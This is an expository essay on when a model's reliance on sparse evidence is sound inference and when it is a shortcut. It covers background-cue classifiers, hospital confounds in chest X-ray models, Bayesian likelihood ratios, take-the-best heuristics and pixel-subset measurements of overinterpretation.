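# When relying on sparse evidence is legitimate inference and when it is a shortcut

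## What counts as sparse evidence and what counts as a shortcut

Machine-learning models often answer from a small part of their input. An image classifier (a program that assigns a label such as "cow" to a picture) may need only a patch of the picture, and a language model may need only one word of a question. *Sparse evidence* is a small share of the input, or of a model's written reasoning, that is enough to determine the answer. Relying on it is sometimes sound, but sometimes it is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on data like the training data and fails under conditions the designers wanted the system to handle. A sound rule and a shortcut can give identical answers on every example anyone has checked.

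The standard example of a shortcut is an image classifier that recognises a cow by the grass around it. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran three cow photographs through a commercial labelling service. For cows in a pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

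You need only the last digit to tell whether a forty-digit number is even. That digit is probably a smaller share of the input than the grass in a photo of a cow. But the last digit is enough for every whole number, whereas grass accompanies cows only where people keep and photograph them on grass.

### Training and distribution shift

A classifier learns to recognise cows from labelled examples rather than from a definition. Its designers collect n pictures xᵢ, each with its correct label yᵢ, and choose a loss function ℓ that grows as the output of the model f departs from the label. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, to reduce the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). This average does not specify which part of the picture the model should use. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that training will favour the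 background if it is closely correlated with the label and easier to learn than the animal.

A rule's average error reveals little about how it will do on different data. Suppose that 95% of cow pictures show grass and 95% of camel pictures show sand. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" is then wrong on only 5% of the data, but it would be wrong on 95% if the backgrounds were swapped.

That swap is an extreme *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it later meets. The usual test of a model misses it. Developers divide one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so whatever links grass to cows in the training part also links them in the test part. (In the jargon, such test data are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed. Data from a different distribution are *o.o.d.*, out-of-distribution.)

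Beery and colleagues took 57,868 images from twenty camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, and trained a classifier on images from ten of them. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those ten places and 41.04% of images from places it had never seen. Cropping each picture to the animal to remove scenery lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new places, so scenery probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Lighting and camera type also vary from trap to trap.

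Those figures are from 2018, and newer measurements suggest that dependence on background is a matter of degree, with models mainly using the object and getting some help from the scene. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into other scenes, varying each object's distance from the kind of object that originally belonged there. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by roughly 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant. They measured distance in a space derived from classifiers themselves, and distances from a hierarchy of word meanings gave different curves. Accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain backgrounds than for the original photographs. When the researchers erased the object and filled in the hole, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time, with about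 a thousand classes to choose from.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a harder test, with questions built around misleading correlations. In mid-2025 the best of the 15 vision-language models it evaluated answered only 37.1% of them correctly, but the benchmark was developed from questions that one such model had already got wrong.

### Why the definition needs an intended task

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule from inputs to labels that gets the training examples right and passes a test on data from the same distribution (i.i.d.), but fails on data from a different distribution (o.o.d.). A rule that also works on o.o.d. data in the way the designers intended is not a shortcut. Much later work builds on this definition.

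"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a small network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when location no longer predicted the category, because it had learned to sort by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on location, shape, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The paper notes that the difference between the intended rule and the shortcut is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". People consider shape the intended rule because they sort objects by shape. An engineer who wanted a device that reports where a symbol sits on a screen would want the location rule and would call shape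 the shortcut.

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, use pictures of birds to show that whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task. If the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds by their anatomy, a model that relies on the water behind the bird is taking a shortcut. If the task is to sort the same pictures by habitat, the water is the relevant feature and the bird's anatomy is the unwanted one. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending their time near water, from accidents of collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better sampling would get rid of the signature, but the water would still be correlated with waterbirds.

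*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines shortcut learning as reliance on the spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. This definition is exact only once somebody has specified what deployment will look like, so it does not replace the designers' intention.

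Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut. They propose one that compares a model's answers with a "ground truth" labelling on pairs of inputs that agree in one feature and differ in another. The labelling therefore specifies what the model is intended to do. The definition is very broad. They prove that, wherever a fully correct feature exists, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature, which makes "shortcut" mean nearly the same as "error".

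### Two meanings of "spurious", and four frames

Papers on shortcuts often use the phrase *spurious correlation*. In statistics, the phrase has an older meaning, which is a correlation that does not reflect causation because two quantities move together by chance or because a third affects both. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate this with the moon. Its phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so brightness correlates with tidal range. Dimming the moonlight would not change the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense. But it is also stable, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

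Machine-learning researchers usually mean something else by "spurious". Ye and colleagues mention the statistical sense, but they call features such as background and texture spurious because these "tend to change with shifts in real-world data distributions". By that standard, moonlight is a good cue for tides even though it doesn't cause them. Whether a good cue must be a cause is disputed, but a researcher who calls a correlation spurious is often making no claim about causes.

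Bell and Wang set out to find what such researchers appeal to instead. They searched Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and kept papers with at least one citation and a free PDF. That gave 713. From a random 200 they kept 49 relevant ones, added 16 influential works from the bibliographies, and drew up their categories from those 65. Then they applied the categories to the remaining 513 papers and kept 222, for a final sample of 287. They call the categories *pragmatic frames*:

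- **Relevance:** models should use correlations that bear on the task (104 papers, 36%).
- **Generalisability:** models should use correlations that hold on unseen data (126 papers, 44%).
- **Human-likeness:** models should use correlations that a person would use for the same task (53 papers, 18%).
- **Harmfulness:** models should avoid correlations that do social or ethical harm (80 papers, 28%).

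A paper can invoke several frames, so the shares overlap. Only 12 papers (4%) took a causal view. The counts are rough because Bell and Wang settled on four categories using the first 65 papers, and readers who already have categories tend to fit later papers into them, even if they look for a fifth, as Bell and Wang did.

### The X-ray token, and cases where the frames disagree

Bell and Wang's own test case comes from medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They scored each network by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on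 new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

Much of the network's advantage on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on came from their very different rates of pneumonia. The disease appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled test. To check that networks use this difference, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on X-rays from the training hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

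The best-known detail is a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, and that often looks different from one hospital to the next. The heatmap that highlights this token came from a separate network, which Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital (it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays). Geirhos and colleagues and Bell and Wang mistakenly write that the pneumonia model learned to detect the token. A pneumonia model could exploit the token, but the evidence that such models do exploit the hospital's identity comes from the experiment with unequal rates.

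In the story as people usually tell it, though, the model infers disease from the token. That fails on relevance, because the token shows nothing of the lungs, and on generalisability, because the link between token and disease is specific to two hospitals. No radiologist would diagnose pneumonia from a token. The model would also rank a sick patient at the low-rate hospital lower, which is a harm, though nobody measured it in this simulated screening task. The model fails under all four frames, so it hardly matters which one a researcher has in mind.

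The criteria disagree about chest drains. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a drain in the image is strong evidence for the diagnosis at any hospital with similar practice. Zech and colleagues warned that models using such cues "may even generalize well" but still have little clinical value, because the emergency patients who most need the diagnosis have no drain yet. Such a model would pass a test across hospitals, but relevance and harm count against it. Whether its inference is human-like is unclear, since a radiologist who saw a drain would draw the same one.

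Models differ in how much they rely on chest drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that scored 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In their own test, MedCLIP, a medical model trained on images and text, showed a smaller gap, scoring 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They urge caution about even this smaller gap, because three of the five images they inspected by eye showed a drain that the dataset's labels had missed.

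The frames also lead to different answers about abuse filters. Minority groups are frequent targets of online hate, so mentions of them correlate with toxicity, and Bell and Wang accept that this correlation is true and stable. The cue generalises, but a filter that uses it also penalises people who innocently describe themselves as gay. Hair colour is nearly the reverse. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 95% of the blond people are women, and models trained to classify hair colour tend to pick up on gender. Gender is irrelevant to the task, but Bell and Wang doubt that this correlation does much harm.

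Even the example of recognizing a cow by the grass around it is not entirely clear-cut. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also react faster to objects in expected surroundings, so some use of context is human-like even where a strict view of relevance would forbid it. How much a model relies on context matters. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) grants that context can sometimes help recognition, but it also describes a model that reported absent objects because their usual surroundings were present in 56% to 65% of test cases, which no frame would justify.

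### Three things "sparse" can mean

"Sparse" is also ambiguous. It can mean few *parts* of the input. Geirhos and colleagues cite image classifiers whose decision depends on one pixel, and the language model BERT, which beat chance at picking the right line of argument by detecting the word "not". It can also mean few *kinds* of cue. A standard network of that period classified a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture covers the whole animal, so the network may use thousands of pixels while ignoring shape. For a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, "sparse" can mean few *steps*, where the first lines already fix the answer and the remaining text doesn't change it.

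Each of these is different from a shortcut. The last digit of a long number is a single part of the input, but it is legitimate evidence. A shortcut can also use abundant evidence. Zech and colleagues trained a network to name the hospital an X-ray came from and divided each image into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of the regions were each enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia model that exploited this would be taking a shortcut.

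### Why this matters for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, but a system can be right in testing for reasons that do not hold later. Its score alone may not reveal this. *Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) describes a model that ranked first on a chest X-ray benchmark without access to any images. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) examines the problem in robots that act on instructions. If an irrelevant object in view regularly appears with a given instruction during training, the robot can learn to respond to the object and ignore the instruction. It will still seem obedient as long as the object and the instruction keep appearing together.

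*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar failure in software agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. The agents learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematics problems by running code. The experimenters had attached a pair of formatting tags to the factual questions, and when they put the same tags on a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web. An agent can depend on such a cue and still have a low average error, so the paper measures the dependence by how far the error on the worst combination of task and cue exceeds the average.

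## How a few strong cues can justify a confident answer

In the earlier example, grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the camel pictures. If the two animals are equally common, someone who sees only a corner of grass should be 95% confident that the animal is a cow. This follows from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule also shows when that confidence is no longer justified.

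### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.5 is odds of 1, and a probability of 0.95 is odds of 19. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before. The second bracket is the *likelihood ratio*, or how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For grass, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. Even prior odds therefore become 19 to 1, which is a probability of 19/20, or 0.95. The formula has no term for how much of the picture the grass takes up.

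A strong cue doesn't justify a confident answer if it points to something rare enough, because the prior odds matter as much as the likelihood ratio. If only one picture in a hundred showed a cow, the odds after seeing grass would be 19/99, a probability of about 0.16.

The ratio also depends on how the evidence was selected. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, a paper on human reasoning, makes the general point that likelihoods rest on a theory of that selection. For example, grass in a corner chosen at random is different evidence from grass in a corner that somebody chose because it had grass.

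### Copies and screening off

Suppose a model also measures greenness, which appears exactly when grass does. Greenness then also has a likelihood ratio of 19, and a model that multiplied the two ratios would get odds of 361 to 1, or 99.7%. But multiplying is only correct if the cues are independent given the answer, meaning that among cow pictures the grassy ones are no greener than the others, and likewise among camel pictures. The correct factor for greenness is its likelihood ratio among pictures already known to show grass. All of those are green, whichever animal they show, so the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 95%. The model would therefore be wrong on one in 20 grassy pictures, although the probability it computed implies one in 362.

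In the language of probability, grass *screens off* greenness from the answer, which means that once you know about the grass, greenness adds no information about the animal. This can happen even when one cue is an imperfect copy of the other. If the greenness measurement were wrong in 10% of pictures, at the same rate for both animals and both backgrounds, its ratio would be about 6 (0.86 / 0.14) on its own but still 1 once you had seen the grass.

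The strictest justification for relying on sparse evidence is screening off, where one small part of the input, once known, makes the rest irrelevant to the answer. For example, the last digit of a whole number determines whether the number is even, so ignoring the other digits loses nothing. Few cues in photographs or sentences screen off the rest of the input in this way.

A weaker condition is enough to settle the answer, though not the confidence. Suppose three independent cues have likelihood ratios of 19, 4 and 2, and the prior odds are even. If the two weaker cues both point against the strong one, the odds are 19/8, a probability of 0.70. If all three agree, the probability is 0.99. The strong cue decides the answer either way, so a model that uses only that cue will give the same answers as one that uses all three. But its confidence will always be 0.95, which is right on average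 but too high when the weaker cues both disagree with the strong one and too low when they both agree.

### Defeaters

Now suppose that the picture with the grass also shows a hump. Suppose too that humps are visible in 90% of camel pictures and, because of the camera angle, in 1% of cow pictures, whatever the background. The odds of a cow then fall from 19 to 19/90, and the probability from 0.95 to 0.17. The hump is a *defeater*, further evidence that should lower confidence in a conclusion drawn from a cue. Philosophers call it a rebutting defeater because it supports the opposite conclusion.

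An undercutting defeater instead removes the cue's support for the conclusion. For example, a caption might show that the photograph comes from a zoo that keeps both species on grass. Every picture from that zoo shows grass, so the ratio for grass is 1 and the probability returns to 0.5, even though the caption isn't evidence for a camel.

Before anyone looks for a hump, 0.95 is the right figure, because it allows for the camels that turn up on grass. Once the hump is visible, ignoring it requires a reason. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed in 1947 that an estimate of probability should use all the available evidence, and the statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that it is irrational to leave recorded observations unused, as Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recount in *Homo Heuristicus*. The usual excuse for leaving evidence out is that gathering it takes time and money, as a doctor's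 tests do, but an image classifier receives the whole picture at once.

### When the likelihood ratio changes

Now suppose the pictures come from a new region, where grass appears in 60% of cow pictures and 40% of camel pictures. The likelihood ratio is 60/40 = 1.5, so a corner of grass justifies a probability of only 0.60 that the picture shows a cow. The model has not been trained on pictures from this region, so it still gives 0.95.

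A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 95% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.95 should be correct. The grass rule was calibrated in the old region, but in the new one its answers at 95% confidence are right 60% of the time. Calibration, like error rate, therefore depends on both the model and the data it is tested on, and a calibration test on the old pictures would not reveal the problem.

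The model used one cue in both regions, so it failed because the cue's ratio no longer held, not because it had too few cues. Using more cues would not necessarily have helped. If a model used three independent background cues, and each cue's rates changed from 95% and 5% to 60% and 40%, the model would assign a probability of 99.99% to a cow when all three pointed to one. The correct figure would be 77%. Spreading weight over many cues protects a model only to the extent that the cues don't fail together. The model's reliability depends on which cues keep their ratios, and researchers disagree about whether those cues have to be causes.

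### Take-the-best

*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a deliberately simple procedure for sorting heart attack patients by risk, using at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 91 is high risk, regardless of the other answers. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is low risk, and an older patient's classification depends on whether they have sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat. The procedure was more accurate than some statistical methods that used up to 19 variables.

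The rule that psychologists have tested most is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed as a model of how people answer questions such as "Which has more inhabitants, Hamburg or Cologne?" It works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, take the most valid cue you have not yet tried and look up its value for each city.
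3. If one city has a positive value and the other does not, stop and choose the city with the positive value.
4. Otherwise go back to step 2. If no cues remain, guess.

A cue's *validity* is the share of pairs for which it gives the correct answer, counting only the pairs it distinguishes. When one German city has a football team in the top league and another does not, the city with the team is larger in 87% of pairs. Before the cue is checked, each city is equally likely to be the larger one, so a validity of 0.87 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7. The take-the-best heuristic therefore checks cues in descending order of likelihood ratio and answers from the first one that distinguishes the cities. The most valid cue, whether a city is the national capital, is never wrong but distinguishes only 2% of pairs. Whether a city has hosted an exposition is a cue with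 a validity of 0.91, and it distinguishes 25% of pairs.

Once a cue has decided the matter in take-the-best, no combination of cues further down the list can reverse the answer, even if they give good reason to doubt it.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, using nine cues. They simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different shares of the facts about them, and gave each one all 3,403 pairs of cities. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right on 65.8% of pairs. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method of weighting each cue and adding them up, was right on 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up an average of 5.9 cue values per pair, out of a possible 20.

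The two methods tied, but this did not yet test prediction, because neither method learned from some cities and then was tested on others. The regression calculated its weights from the actual populations of the cities in the quiz, and take-the-best started with the true order of the cues.

### Less is more

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran that harder test in 1999 on 20 sets of real data. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) describes the design. The sets contained 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues, and the topics included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and school drop-out rates. In its worked example, the researchers drew half the cities at random, used that half to order the cues, and tested the methods on the other half.

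The example uses six cues to compare homelessness in 50 American cities. Rent control is the most valid cue, at 0.90. Los Angeles has rent control and Chicago does not, so take-the-best correctly picks Los Angeles as the city with more homelessness. New York also has rent control, so the rule wrongly ranks it above Chicago (New York has 5,024 homeless people per million and Chicago has 6,618). Los Angeles and New York match on the first five cues and differ only on the sixth, the amount of public housing.

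Todd and Gigerenzer give the averages over all 20 sets. Minimalist is a version of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order. Tallying, which they call Dawes's rule, counts the cues for and against each option without weighting them.

| Method | Cues used | Correct on the data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
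| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known data best but predicted new data less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. Gigerenzer and his collaborators call such results *less-is-more effects*, because a method that used less information was more accurate and also took less effort.

In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors: a neural network, two methods that compare each new case with stored examples, and a method that builds decision trees. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities, but did worse when they were trained on more. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that Chater's group tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton tested the methods only on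 unseen cities, take-the-best did best at every sample size.

Each of these tests randomly divides a single data set. Todd and Gigerenzer also claim that "important cues are likely to remain important" even when the environment changes somewhat, as April stays rainy in northern places year after year. That may well be true of April, but the tests on the 20 data sets don't cover changing environments. They show that take-the-best works with few examples, whereas the grass rule fails because the examples have changed.

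### Bias and variance

Why would a method that uses all the cues do worse? Gigerenzer and Brighton divide a method's expected error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

If we train a method many times, each time on a different random sample, its bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth, and its variance is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part that no method can predict. A flexible method can follow almost any pattern, which keeps bias low, but it also follows chance patterns in the sample, which raises variance. When Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London, more complicated curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one (a polynomial of degree four) best predicted the other days.

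Regression estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for its overlap with all the others, and those estimates are unstable when there are few examples. Take-the-best only ranks the cues, scoring each one separately.

An experiment by Gigerenzer and Brighton suggests that take-the-best gets its advantage from ignoring the overlap between cues, not from stopping early. They changed the rule so that it ranked each cue by its validity among the pairs that earlier cues had failed to separate. The altered rule still answered from a single cue, but its accuracy on the German cities fell to the level of the more complex methods. Ignoring overlap can cause serious errors in a model that multiplies the ratios for grass and greenness, because the model counts the same evidence twice. Take-the-best avoids this error because it never combines cues.

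Ignoring the overlap is still risky. The altered version predicted better than take-the-best in an artificial environment where the cues were uncorrelated and take-the-best had no bias.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) argue in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that less-is-more effects are compatible with the view, held by Carnap and Good, that one should use all the evidence. The effects seem to contradict that view, but the paper argues that ignoring information is not what makes the heuristics work.

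Their starting point is *ridge regression*, which chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here X contains the cues for each training comparison and y records which option was correct. The first term penalises errors on the training data, the second penalises large weights, and θ sets the balance between them. When θ is zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ is mathematically the same as a stronger *prior* (a belief held before seeing the data) that the weights lie near zero.

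Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is already known, so that a higher league position, for example, can only count in a football team's favour. They then keep strengthening the prior. All the weights shrink towards zero, but they also become equal relative to one another, and only their relative sizes matter for choosing between two options. At the limit, the model just counts cues, which is called tallying. It still receives the training data, but its prior is so strong that no data can change its answers.

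Take-the-best needs a second model, which makes a separate prediction from each cue, adjusted for the other cues, and uses a prior that penalises the adjustments. With no penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. An infinite penalty removes the adjustments, so each cue's weight reflects only its own validity, and choosing the most extreme prediction reproduces take-the-best.

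Ordinary regression and the heuristics are therefore two ends of one scale, and Parpart and colleagues could test the models in between on the same 20 data sets. Models with a prior of intermediate strength were the most accurate in all 20. These models use every cue and every overlap between cues, but give the training data less weight than ordinary regression does. The heuristics had beaten regression because regression starts with no prior, which reduces its accuracy when data are scarce. On house prices, take-the-best was more accurate than regression with 20 training cases but less accurate with 100.

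Gigerenzer and colleagues advocate simple heuristics, but they report that a Bayesian network predicted better than take-the-best across the 20 problems, by up to three percentage points on average. The network estimates the important dependencies between cues, and it took days of computing time.

However, Parpart and colleagues plot accuracy on the test cases for each strength of prior, so the best strength is known only after testing. Someone with a new problem has to choose the strength in advance, whereas take-the-best requires no such choice. They also acknowledge that the argument that more information can only help assumes a prior that describes the environment correctly. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) turns the idea into a practical method that pulls the weights towards a heuristic's answer instead of towards zero.

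*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) defends early stopping on different grounds. It considers an agent that is unsure how reliable its cue weights are, and derives that the agent does best to go through the cues in order of validity and stop after a limited number, where "best" is defined by the theory's own measure, expected free energy. If the cues meet a certain condition, the agent makes the same choices as take-the-best, and 26,696 simulated comparisons produced no mismatch. The simulations confirm that the two procedures agree, but don't test how well either predicts real data.

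### How often the world suits such rules

Take-the-best is safest when each cue outweighs all the weaker ones combined, as in the example with ratios of 19, 4 and 2. Gigerenzer and colleagues call such environments non-compensatory and prove that no weighted sum of the cues can beat take-the-best in them. But only 4 of their 20 environments were non-compensatory.

Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, found more favourable results in 51 natural environments. Besides non-compensatory weights, Şimşek examined dominance, where one option is at least as good as the other on every cue, and cumulative dominance, where one option's running total never falls behind as cues are added from most to least important. All three were prevalent, and simple rules matched, and occasionally exceeded, the accuracy of a weighted sum. The two findings are compatible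 because an environment can fail the strict test on its weights while dominance still settles many of the comparisons. When one option dominates, any cue that separates the two gives the same answer as all the cues together.

The number of available cues also matters. Gigerenzer and colleagues prove that take-the-best beats tallying in most small environments with few cues relative to the number of objects. If every possible fallible cue were available, tallying would get every comparison right, because the cues' errors would offset one another. The 20 data sets had 7.7 cues on average. A photograph has far more, so it is doubtful how far the results apply to image classifiers.

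In the most extensive recent comparison, *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 for children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000. They used more than 15,000 survey features recorded up to age nine and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They compared the model-building procedure that had done best in preliminary tests with a regression on a single feature, using R², where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

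For the median outcome, the elaborate procedure gained 0.01. The one-feature regression did better for 31% of outcomes, even though it was itself among the procedure's candidates. Cantrell and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of picking the best candidate. They had only 2,121 families, so a larger sample might favour the complex models more. The gap was larger for height at 15, where the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33 and the best procedure gave 0.62, but adding one more feature, the child's height for age at nine, brought the simple model to 0.62 as well.

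However, height was among the most predictable outcomes, and the median R² for the elaborate procedure was only 0.03. For most of these outcomes, one feature did about as well as thousands because hardly anything in the survey predicted them, and the best available cue can still have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

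## Measuring how little of an image a classifier needs

In the examples with grass and humps, the cues had names, and anyone could count how often each appeared. An image classifier receives only pixels, and nobody tells it which ones make up a cue. To find out how much of an image it needs, researchers hide pixels and measure how its confidence changes.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of pixels S for which

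f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the model's confidence in its answer, τ is a threshold such as 0.99, and x_S is the image x with each pixel outside S replaced by its average value over the data set. These averages should give the model as little information as possible.

Even a thumbnail of 1,024 pixels has 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, far too many to try. The procedure therefore works greedily:

1. Start with the whole image. Mask each visible pixel in turn, note the model's confidence, and put the pixel back.
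2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss hurt confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, recording the order in which they went.
4. Starting from the blank image, restore pixels in reverse order until confidence reaches τ. The restored pixels are the subset.

Step 3 continues until the image is blank because confidence can fall below the threshold τ and then recover as more pixels are removed, so stopping at the first drop might miss a smaller set. Removing any one pixel from the final subset lowers confidence below τ, but the greedy search doesn't test every subset, so a smaller one may exist.

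The search can also continue by masking the first subset and looking for another in the remaining pixels, until those pixels no longer support the answer. This gives two subsets if a model answers "car" whenever it detects either wheels or a windscreen, but only one, containing both features, if the answer requires both.

For p pixels, the ranking takes about p²/2 runs of the model. This is practical for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 thumbnails in ten classes, where finding one subset takes 30 to 60 seconds. ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand classes, and at 299 × 299 pixels, each would need about four billion runs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, replaced the trial of each pixel with a gradient, which estimates in one calculation how confidence would change if each pixel faded slightly towards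 the average. The method masks the 100 pixels whose removal seems likely to reduce confidence least, recalculates the gradient, and repeats, so it needs about 900 rounds per photograph. It still runs the final subset through the model to check that confidence reaches the threshold, but the subset may be larger than the one the slower method would find.

### Overinterpretation

Carter and colleagues used these tools to argue that standard classifiers are prone to *overinterpretation*, finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. They ran the slow version on the CIFAR-10 test images that ResNet20, a small image network, had classified with at least 99% confidence. On average, 2.4% of the image, or about 24 pixels, was enough to keep that confidence.

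Next they kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image (51 out of 1,024) and set the rest to zero, the average value. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on both the full images and the reduced ones, and its confidence was on average 0.035 higher on the reduced ones. A new ResNet20 trained only on reduced images also scored 92.5% on reduced versions of new images. When the 5% was chosen at random, a network trained on such images scored 50.3%, and the original network did no better than chance. Four people who classified 100 images showing only the top-ranked 5% of pixels got 19.2% right, compared with 10% expected from guessing. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half.

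On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to be 90% confident. Many of these subsets of pixels look wrong to a person. For a pizza, they were on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, in the sky. When the researchers trained a new Inception v3 on the chosen 10% of pixels, it scored 71.4%, compared with 77.2% for the original on full images.

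The ImageNet figure is less striking given that a network trained on a *random* 10% of pixels scored 64.5%. With five guesses per picture, the random version did better than the chosen one (85.4% against 83.7%). Ten per cent of an ImageNet photograph is almost 9,000 pixels, which form a coarse copy of the whole scene when they are scattered at random. A network may well be able to identify the object from that copy, so "10% of the pixels" is a poor measure of how sparse the evidence is.

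Reading much into where the pixels lie is also risky, because their location depends partly on the search that found them. Carter and colleagues found that the ImageNet subsets cluster near the borders and concluded that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But the fast version of the search also produced edge-heavy subsets on CIFAR-10, where the slow version had produced a different pattern for the same kind of network. For ResNet20, the slow version's pixels clustered along the bottom edge, but most of that cluster moved towards the centre once the researchers broke ties at random.

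Pixel subsets that are enough for one network are often not enough for another. One ResNet18, a larger relative of ResNet20, correctly classified 94.8% of the subsets it had chosen. A second ResNet18, with the same design and training data but a different random start, correctly classified only 25.8% of them. Two networks of other designs got 29.2% and 27.5%. Carter and colleagues took this as a sign that many different rules can fit the training data.

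### How a mask can give away the answer

The case for overinterpretation relies heavily on a network trained only on remnants. Its ability to classify new remnants is taken to show that those few pixels contain real evidence about the object. But a network with access to the whole image selected those pixels, so the selection is also evidence, just as a corner of grass that somebody chose from a photo can be more informative than a random corner of grass.

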